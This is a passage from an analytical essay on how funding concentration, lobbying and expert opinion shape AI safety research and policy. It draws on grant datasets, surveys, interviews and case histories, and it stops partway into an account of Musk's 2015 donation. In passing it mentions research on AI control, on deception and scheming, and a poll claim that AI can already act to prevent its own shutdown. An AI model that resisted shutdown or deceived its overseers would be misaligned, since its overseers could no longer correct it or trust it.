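The index would be 100² = 10,000 if one donor gave all the money, and 10 × 10² = 1,000 if ten donors gave equal amounts. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones, so the index depends mainly on the biggest donors.

Applied to Manifund's figures, in millions of dollars, the calculation looks like this:

| Funder | 2025 giving | 2026 forecast | Share of 2026 forecast (%) | Share squared |
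|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54.0 | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13.5 | 182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 10.8 | 117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5.4 | 29 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | 5.4 | 29 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2.4 | 6 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | 2.9 | 2 |
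| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 100 | about 3,300 |

An index of 3,300 is about what three equal donors would produce. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Research funding isn't a market in the same sense, but researchers Coefficient turns down have few other places to ask for a comparable sum. The 2025 index was about 5,400, with Coefficient's share at 72 per cent, so private funding seems to be getting less concentrated even as Coefficient more than doubles its giving.

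The figure depends on the accuracy of the list behind it. Moskovitz also gives through SFF and has offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors share evaluators. Adding those gifts to Coefficient's total, and Tallinn's $10 million for Lightcone to his own, raises the index to about 3,500. But Coefficient also directs money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, which came to more than $200 million across all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That was up to a fifth of its total giving. If a fifth of its AI money in 2026 comes from many small donors, an index of who owns the money falls to about 2,400, while an index of who chooses the grants stays above 3,000 because Coefficient's staff advise on all of its giving. Who chooses the grants probably affects research priorities more than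 who owns the money.

The 2026 figures are also forecasts. In August, a forecast in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's giving at $350 million, but by November the forecast was $200 million. Using the higher figure would lower the index to about 3,000. Some grants cover more than one year, such as Redwood's two-year grant of $70 million, so adding up commitments overstates what researchers will spend in 2026. Some money appears twice because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants.

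Leaving out governments and companies distorts the figure most. Nobody publishes how much they spend on safety research, but if ten of them each spent a hypothetical $100 million a year, Coefficient's share would drop from 54 to 35 per cent and the index to about 1,500. Independent researchers can't easily use company money, though, because most of it pays for the companies' own staff. The higher index therefore better describes the funding choices of someone at a nonprofit, while the lower one better describes the field as a whole.

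### Whether topics follow the money

A small group of donors could still have little effect on research topics if they funded whatever researchers already wanted to do. The most detailed attempt to compare grants with topics is a dataset published in July 2026. It lists 323 AI safety events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, alongside yearly counts of papers that use each topic's vocabulary.

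Grants for AI governance, which covers laws, standards and institutions, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. They had already reached $10.3 million in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so donors seem to have started funding governance before most politicians took an interest. But these yearly figures leave out 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. That grant was three times as large as the 2023 total, and the rise looks smooth partly because the figures omit it.

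The number of interpretability papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset has only about $1 million in grants for the topic. The dataset's compiler calculates that interpretability has 37 times as many papers as it would if it produced them at the field's average rate per grant dollar.

Interpretability research has had funding that the grant dataset doesn't show. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have paid their own staff to do it, and a general grant to an organisation that does some interpretability research may not count towards the topic. The dataset also breaks down only 79 grants by amount. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Coefficient is Transformer's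 main funder.) If he is right, interpretability did follow money and status, but mostly Anthropic's, and grant records don't include a company's spending on its own research.

Work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way to train models on people's judgments of their answers, shows a third pattern. The number of papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, though the dataset has no grants for the topic in those years. Companies adopted the method because it improved their products. A safety topic can therefore grow very quickly without donors if it has a commercial use.

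Governments became important funders of AI safety research in 2023. Whether they ever gave more than private donors depends on what one counts, and by 2026 they very probably didn't. The dataset's compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset lists about $340 million in government programmes, including £100 million for the British institute and CAD$50 million for Canada's, but much of that is budgets announced for several years. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 alone. The dataset includes only about $28 million from Coefficient for 2024, because it counts technical safety narrowly. Coefficient's own figure of $168 million also covers security and fieldbuilding.

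The paper counts also have weaknesses. The compiler widened the search terms several times, which can make a topic seem to grow, and collected recent events far more thoroughly than old ones. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides a check using a fixed set of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, which a language model sorted by subject. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Among safety papers, the share on interpretability fell from 56 to 33 per cent, and the share on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers) fell from 18 to 1 per cent.

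These falling shares are misleading unless they are converted into numbers of papers. The conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, which gives roughly the following:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 35 | 1,290 |
| Interpretability | 20 | 430 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 13 |

Interpretability grew about twentyfold but lost share. Agent foundations, which many people say donors abandoned, didn't shrink at these conferences, but it stayed small while the rest of the field grew. Its researchers often publish elsewhere, so conference papers miss some of their work.

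Silva argues that political influence and money moved attention from present harms to catastrophic ones. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the papers on AI ethics. Part of this gap comes from the sorting, since each paper had to go into one category and the definition of ethics covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities, which is harder to explain this way because a paper mainly about catastrophic risk could still discuss who would suffer most. But the study didn't link papers to grants, so it can't show that donors caused the omission.

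Donors can also affect topics through the proposals they invite. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, which invites people to start new safety organisations, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Less obviously, donors can narrow the topics by asking for particular methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that calls for technical work discourage researchers from proposing studies of how people use AI, citing OpenAI's Superalignment grants and the Alignment Project as examples. Cost makes this worse, because a computational paper can cost less than $1,000 while a careful study with human participants can cost hundreds of thousands. Grant records don't include the proposals that nobody wrote, so comparing topics with grants probably understates this kind of influence.

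It can be hard to tell what a grant paid for. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, but Redwood had no formal research agenda on AI control until 2023. Open Philanthropy probably backed a group of people, who then found the topic themselves. Still, control research might not exist in its present form without that money.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

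Comparing grants with research topics can't show whether the money influenced the topics, because donors also follow promising research. It would help to see what happens when a donor disappears for reasons unrelated to the research, as in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund shut down.

Between February and August 2022, the Future Fund gave $18.7 million to named AI safety projects, and perhaps $32 million altogether. After the bankruptcy, its staff resigned, the payments stopped and some grantees had to return money. The fund had just opened a competition, with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million, for work that would inform its basic assumptions about AI's future. Future Fund staff told entrants that the prizes would very probably never be paid and suggested sending their work to a competition Open Philanthropy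 planned for 2023.

The loss of FTX funding affected the people involved immediately, but the field as a whole kept growing. In the July 2026 dataset, the number of safety papers rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023 and 2,191 in 2024. Redwood's recorded grants fell from $17.3 million in 2022, including $6.6 million from FTX, to $5.3 million in 2023, yet it set out its agenda on control that same year. Judged by these numbers, the exit of a large donor had little effect on the field.

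But ChatGPT came out in the same month as the bankruptcy, and it brought so many people into AI research that papers would have multiplied with or without FTX. The Future Fund had also existed for less than a year, so many of the projects it funded would still have had unspent money or other income. Other donors stepped in too, with SFF's giving more than doubling in 2023 according to the dataset, although SFF's own figure for that year is lower and implies a smaller increase.

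A better test would compare topics that relied heavily on FTX with similar ones that didn't. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and the effect it estimates is

(change in the topics that relied on FTX) − (change in the topics that didn't).

Suppose that topics of the first kind went from 20 papers a year to 30, and topics of the second kind from 20 to 45. Papers increased in both groups, but the estimated effect of losing FTX would be 10 − 25 = −15 papers a year. Subtracting the second change removes ChatGPT's effect, as long as it affected both groups equally. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for FTX, though someone could make it using FTX's list of grants.

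Open Philanthropy's replacement for FTX's competition drew 135 entries and paid first prizes of $50,000, a small fraction of the $1.5 million that FTX had offered (Schukraft 2023). The question still had a sponsor after FTX only because the other big donor also cared about it. If Coefficient now withdrew, no other donor on Manifund's list could replace even a third of its money, and topics that only Coefficient pays for would be much harder to keep funded than FTX's were.

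### Forums, prizes and career advice

In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community, starting with the Future Fund's grants. They describe a community with shared moral commitments and its own ways of producing knowledge, and look at four places where its ideas spread: online forums and career advising, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

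Their account suggests how a donor's concern can reach a laboratory without the donor talking to anyone there. A student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds an online forum about alignment, and then looks for work on the website of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed describes how the site ranked problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and how its job board sent people to nonprofits and to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. When the student applies for a grant, the topic may feel like a free choice, and in a sense it is. Ahmed says that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them considered themselves part of effective altruism, the movement behind many of these institutions.

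Prizes set the research agenda more directly. A sponsor announces a question, and people spend months on it even though most will win nothing. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy both said they wanted entries that might change their minds about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, which counts against the idea that they were paying for agreement. But a competition about those two questions still draws people away from others, such as how AI affects tenants or hospital patients.

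The study is good evidence that these channels exist, but weaker evidence of how much difference they make, because it doesn't follow similar students who never found the forums. Some of those students would have ended up in AI safety anyway, especially after 2022. Ahmed is also openly critical of the community and thinks its money and lobbying have taken attention from more practical regulation.

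Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, accepts that the community will keep producing research and media but doubts that it is a narrow clique. He argues that its members come from many countries and professions, and include people who build AI and would lose money if governments regulated it strictly. He also points out that the well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development did nothing to slow it. That is a fair point about the community's power over companies, but a donor can change what a graduate student studies far more easily than what Meta releases.

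*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) disputes the view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. It reviews published safety research and finds a broad range of motives and problems. The two accounts are compatible if donors mainly fund work on catastrophic risks, while universities and public agencies pay for much of the rest.

Some people in the field partly agree with the criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) discusses work by Ahmed and her colleagues and proposes research norms to guard against a monoculture. In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found no independent replication, outside audit or external test of any paper's main claim. With so few papers, the true share that have had such a check could still be as high as 28 per cent. Independent checks are one way to expose fashionable but mistaken ideas, and researchers may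 have less reason to look for mistakes if the same few donors pay both the people who make a claim and the people who might check it.

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces these close ties to the field's beginnings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI, began with a small group of private donors. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced its lead donor, Peter Thiel, to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff describe the field as an elite-led project, unlike the mass movements for climate action or animal welfare. Few others would pay for such work in those years, so without private donors the field might have started later, and perhaps with different ideas about which problems mattered most.

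### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Better causal evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have decades of records from one very large funder. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets aside money for topics it chooses. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these targeted calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on. Myers measured how much money each call offered and how similar its topic was to a scientist's earlier work, then looked at who pursued it. If scientists pass up a well-funded call on an unfamiliar topic and pursue one with less money that is closer to their earlier work, the difference in money indicates how much they dislike switching.

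Scientists strongly dislike changing direction. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a fairly small change, took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. Those figures imply an increase from about $330,000 to about $1.3 million a year. The published paper also suggests that targeted calls can be worth the extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue them.

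If the same price of an extra $1 million per scientist applied in AI safety, Coefficient's $1 billion would shift only 1,000 established scientists slightly for one year. But AI researchers would probably need less money than biologists to change topics. A biologist may have built a laboratory around one kind of experiment, and a single result can take years, while many AI experiments take days or weeks.

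Donors can also avoid most of the cost of getting researchers to switch topics by paying newcomers, who don't have one yet. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, ten of them working on a donor's favourite topic. The next year 100 newcomers arrive, and 40 choose that topic because it has scholarships. Its share rises from 10 per cent to 25 per cent (50 of 200), although no established researcher has switched. AI safety has been growing about that fast, so training programmes and career advice may give donors more influence per dollar than large grants to professors.

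*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) remarks that almost no major public funder pays scientists simply to change the focus of their laboratories. AI safety donors do something close to this. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and has made more than 1,200 grants of all kinds, nearly all of them in 2026. Coefficient gave an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Moving from number theory to alignment is a much larger change than those Myers studied. To judge whether such a move is a good use of a mathematician, donors could consult rankings by specialists, such as those collected for *Expert Survey* (2025).

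### Disease lobbying and public research budgets

Private money can also affect what governments pay for. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best tracked federal research funding for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, when patients' groups were gaining influence in Washington. Diseases with strong advocacy organisations received more money, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*. Most patients and their families are not experts in medical research, although they know what it is like to have the disease.

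Best's *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* also finds that advocacy changed how funding decisions were made for all diseases. It changed whom policymakers saw as the beneficiaries of research spending, and it promoted measures for comparing diseases. One such measure is research dollars per death. When officials use it, a disease that kills many people looks neglected and a disabling one that rarely kills looks overfunded, whether or not it has a lobby. Moral judgments about which patients deserved help also came to matter more.

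Something similar could happen with AI. An agency that ranks risks by expected deaths will put even a small chance of human extinction near the top, while one that ranks them by the number of people already affected will put discrimination and fraud there. A donor who persuades officials to adopt one of these measures may affect more grants than a donor who funds research directly.

Best's evidence is observational, so lobbies and budgets may have grown together without one causing the other. A scientific breakthrough, for example, can give patients hope and lead them to lobby, while also attracting public money. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat found that lobbying by groups for rare diseases was associated with "soft earmarks", in which Congress encourages the NIH to support research on a disease without ordering it to. This makes influence more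 plausible because it identifies a step between the lobbyist and the budget, but the NIH might have funded the same research without the encouragement.

AI safety donors have sometimes offered public agencies money instead of lobbying them. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million for the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s programme on safe learning systems. If the NSF would have spent its $15 million on AI safety anyway, the donation added $5 million to the field, but if the NSF would have spent that money on other computer science, the donation influenced how all $20 million was used.

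## What insiders and experts say in interviews and surveys

The people involved can describe what grant lists and lobbying reports leave out, including private conversations, why an official believed one adviser and not another, and why a researcher chose a topic. But they may misjudge how much difference they made.

### How insiders think companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews about regulatory capture, in which policy serves a private interest against the public interest. Wei conducted the interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. He found people through their employers, lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals, and sought people with different backgrounds and ideologies. One interview was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with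 academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. He did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways companies might influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI. These are some of their answers:

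| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence through researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (choosing what to reveal) | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Interviewees gave several examples of agenda-setting, such as the argument that regulation would lose America an AI race with China. Some also complained that companies steer policy discussions toward engineering details, which the companies know best and civil society groups can't follow.

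They described status as working in two ways. Some executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and say that only "the builders" understand AI. Elected officials may also echo an executive because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Berger and colleagues' theory that people mistake rank for ability fits only the executives' claim to know best, because an official who enjoys the company of famous people may know that they aren't experts.

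On academic capture, interviewees said companies influence research by funding laboratories and controlling the computing power that academics need. One pointed out that a company can support academics who already agree with it, so it doesn't have to change anyone's mind. This resembles Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as help for allies.

The interviews are good evidence of how insiders believe influence works, but not of how large it is. Suppose legislative staff hear the China argument in every meeting and it changes one bill in a hundred, while a private promise of money, which hardly anyone hears about, changes one in ten. Nearly every interviewee would name the argument and few would name the promise. The table of channels may also have reminded interviewees of some they wouldn't otherwise have raised. The sample is also tiny, so even if Wei had picked 17 experts at random,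 seven mentions of status would be compatible with anything from about 18 to 67 per cent of all such experts thinking status important.

Most interviewees didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had. They mostly feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older theory of capture, in which big companies ask for strict rules to keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues asked only about industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about philanthropists or celebrities. Many people in industry are also experts on the systems they build. One interviewee recalled company witnesses at a hearing on cryptocurrency who mixed useful expertise with points that suited their employers.

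Only four interviewees thought donations were already important, and another expected them to become so. AI super PACs have since spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, so a similar group would probably rate donations as more important now.

A much larger survey supports the concern about research agendas. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 4,260 AI researchers around the world, collected between June and July 2024. A majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. However, 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, which compete with companies for staff and computing power, and fewer than one in ten of those invited completed the survey. Like the interviews, the survey measured opinions about influence rather than influence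 itself.

Wei and colleagues propose securing knowledge and money that don't come from industry, through more technical staff in government, public computing power for researchers, and independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors. They also suggest stricter conflict-of-interest reviews and including outside groups in discussions before officials draft a law. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough. Many saw no workable remedy for influence through status and friendship, although Wei and colleagues think warning policymakers about it might help.

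### What researchers would fund

If donors and companies have pulled research away from the most useful topics, a ranking by specialists should show it. For *Expert Survey*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and elsewhere invited 515 specialists to rate 105 topics in AI reliability and security. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. Each rated about ten topics on average, in areas they knew.

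They rated importance and tractability from 1 to 5. A topic was important if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, which meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a score for "promise". These are the top and bottom five of the 76 topics with enough ratings, with the number of raters in brackets:

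| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
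| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 |
| 73 | Stopping people from copying a model by querying it | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) | 8.00 |
| 74 | Why oversized models still generalise well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

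The exact order means little with so few raters. If a fourth person had given the top topic a neutral 3 for importance, its average would have dropped from 5 to 4.5 and its score to 19.13, level with tests of hacking ability. Work on finding abilities that models hide or that nobody has measured ranked sixth, and that result is better supported. Sixteen people rated it, more than any other topic, and they agreed closely. The broad pattern of practical testing and monitoring ranking above theory is also better supported, because it rests on many topics.

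The ranking can't be used to judge topics in fairness, accountability, ethics or privacy, because none of the 20 topics under those headings got enough ratings. The shortage doesn't mean that specialists thought them unimportant, since most respondents worked in machine learning or computer science, and the organisers invited 45 more specialists in categories with little coverage only ten days before the survey closed.

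Donors were already funding several of the highly ranked topics. Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. It was also inviting proposals for a further $40 million across 21 areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn also funded Epoch AI, which forecasts what AI will be able to do. Research on controlling untrusted models, the speciality of Redwood Research, ranked fifteenth.

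The match is poorer elsewhere. Researchers have published hundreds of interpretability papers a year, but tracing the circuits inside a model, one of the field's main branches, ranked sixtieth in the survey, and the raters disagreed sharply about it. Recorded grants for interpretability were small, so here the specialists' ranking is closer to what donors funded than to what researchers published. This comparison is rough because grant records don't use the survey's categories and the survey left out governance, which has received many grants.

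A donor could accept specialists' ranking of topics and still sensibly fund a lower-ranked one, so a mismatch between the ranking and donors' spending wouldn't show that donors had made a mistake. Suppose specialists rank topic A above topic B, and companies already spend $100 million a year on A and nothing on B. Another $10 million would increase spending on A by a tenth, but it would pay for the first work on B.

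Priorities also depend on the size of the donor. Specialists gave access controls for AI models 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, which put the controls forty-fourth. The low score is partly because the question was about spending $10 million over two years, which may be too little to secure a large company's systems. Coefficient Giving, which can commit hundreds of millions, might reasonably rank security much higher.

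Specialists may also favour their own work. The organisers mainly invited people who had written the papers used as examples of each topic, then encouraged them to rate areas they knew. Such a bias would help explain why 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one topic both important and tractable, but the answers were anonymous, so nobody can check how much it affected the scores. Respondents weren't all promoting their own fields, though. The three who rated the theory of deep learning had chosen it as a field they knew, and they gave some of its topics the lowest scores in the survey.

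### How far experts disagree

Bringing a donor's priorities closer to expert opinion requires knowing what experts think, which is hard to establish on catastrophic risk because they disagree so widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. The average of their estimates, about 50 per cent, does not reflect either man's view.

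Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he emailed. Two-thirds were academics. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including several about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are some of the average ratings:

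| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field sees two camps, one that thinks of AI as a controllable tool and one that thinks of it as an agent people may fail to control. But the camps overlap. Of all respondents, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both. These people may think the public debate exaggerates a risk that still deserves research.

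The choice of experts can change the overall answer. The average rating for "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 3.13, a slight agreement, because academics dominated the sample. If the three groups in the table counted equally, the average would be 2.80, a slight disagreement. A government or donor can therefore decide much of what an expert panel will conclude by choosing its members, even if every member is honest and well qualified.

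Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the concepts safety researchers use. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. He infers that experts need a better grounding in these ideas. But worry may also lead people to read about safety, in which case teaching the concepts to sceptics might not change their minds. People who know what a theory predicts also haven't necessarily tested it. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

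Survey results also depend on how the questions are asked. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues regard this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term dangers, but they put answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, and loss of human agency in separate categories. Adding those would raise the figure to at most about 10 per cent. Field cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40 per cent of researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance.

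These results can all be true. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe but is certain that criminals will misuse AI could easily name misuse as the main worry. A donor deciding whether to fund work on extinction needs the researcher's estimate of its probability and a judgment about which lines of work could reduce it, and neither can be inferred from the researcher's top worry alone.

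Experts agree more on narrower questions. In *Expert Survey*, the five topics with the least disagreement all involved evaluating, monitoring or securing systems, while the most disputed was how to build provably safe systems. A donor who backed or refused to back provably safe designs would be taking a side in an open argument, but ignoring the case for better tests would go against a fairly settled view, at least among the few experts who answered.

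### How well informed officials feel

Officials who have to choose between such experts often don't feel equipped to. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,028 elected officials in American counties, towns and cities, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Just over half said they didn't feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI (54 per cent in the detailed results, 52 in the summary), and about 30 per cent said they did.

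Many still had firm views. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the two surveys, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. The release of ChatGPT between the surveys may explain the rise, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes. An official may reasonably want rules without knowing how to write them, but will then depend on whoever offers to help with the details.

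These officials don't sit in Congress or state legislatures, and most expected to make no decisions about AI within the next few years. By now many will have had to learn more. They were also rating their own knowledge, and could have rated it too high or too low. An official who has read enough to see how complicated liability law is may feel less informed than one who has just watched an interview with a confident investor.

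A poll of the public suggests that such self-assessments are a poor way to identify experts. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and included 16 questions about what AI can already do. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Respondents who called their knowledge advanced or expert tended to have views like those of people who scored badly. Both groups were more open than others to letting technology companies guide development. The test isn't a neutral measure of knowledge, since some of the answers it counts as correct are debated, such as that AI can already act to prevent its own shutdown.

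### Whom the public trusts

In the same poll, university researchers were the most trusted source of guidance on AI safety. International bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists were also among the most trusted. One in five people trusted nobody. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, people put the companies building it fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

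Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31 per cent of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The global average was 54 per cent, and the figure for Singapore was 81 per cent. The question did not separate regulators' staff from the politicians above them, and people may trust the staff more. The polls also ask about different tasks, so they show roughly that people trust university researchers more than company leaders and politicians, but not by how much.

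A RAND survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. Universities weren't among the options. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that the most common answer was "none of the above". They treat this answer as having no opinion, but some people who gave it may have distrusted every option, as one in five respondents did in the Bryson Gillette poll. Among people who did choose one of the options, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business, over private firms or the US government alone.

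University researchers may come first partly because people have a low opinion of the alternatives. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared AI research would have dangerous unintended consequences.

People can trust researchers and still disagree with them. In 2024 surveys reported by Stanford HAI, 73 per cent of 1,013 American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of 5,410 members of the public. The trust people report in a poll also may not determine what persuades them. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a text about AI and the environment changed opinions by about the same amount whether it came from a scientist or a news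 outlet.

Americans do not want researchers to settle everything either. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 what debate about AI policy should focus on. On average, they gave 57 per cent to science and 42 per cent to the public's values.

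## Four case histories

Interviews and polls record what people think about influence. To find out whether someone changed a particular decision, researchers can use process tracing. They list the steps that must have happened if the person did change it, look for evidence of each, and ask what else could explain the outcome.

Suppose someone claims that a donor's letter led a senator to amend an AI bill. For that to be true, the senator or her staff must have read the letter, it must have changed what they wanted, and the amendment must still have been in the bill at the vote. TASO's *Process tracing*, a guide from a British education research centre, recommends drawing such steps as a graph, marking each point where somebody could have chosen differently, and asking what would have happened if they had.

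Some evidence is much stronger than other evidence. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, would call a lunch between the donor and the senator a "straw in the wind", because it fits too many explanations. A "hoop test" is a condition the claim has to meet. For example, if the senator drafted the amendment before the donor's letter arrived, the letter didn't cause it. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false, such as the donor's odd wording in the senator's amendment.

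Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the letter caused the amendment, and assumes that the donor's wording would appear in 30 per cent of cases where a letter was the cause and 2 per cent of cases where it wasn't. Finding the wording makes the odds 30 to 2, a probability of about 94 per cent. Not finding it makes the odds 70 to 98, or about 42 per cent, so its absence is only weak evidence against the claim.

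Collier (2011) notes in a 2019 addendum to his article on the method that rival explanations don't always exclude one another. The letter and a union's phone calls might both have mattered. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* also warns against testing a favourite explanation first and considering others only when problems with it appear. This mistake is easy to make with famous people, because everyone already knows they were involved.

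### Musk's gift for AI safety research

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then a new nonprofit run by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Soon afterwards Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had never worked in AI safety research, gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

Musk said he was following the experts. Leading AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for AI safety research, and the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* says their agreement moved him to donate. That can't be the whole explanation, because he had already warned in August 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The letter may have persuaded him that serious researchers would accept the money.

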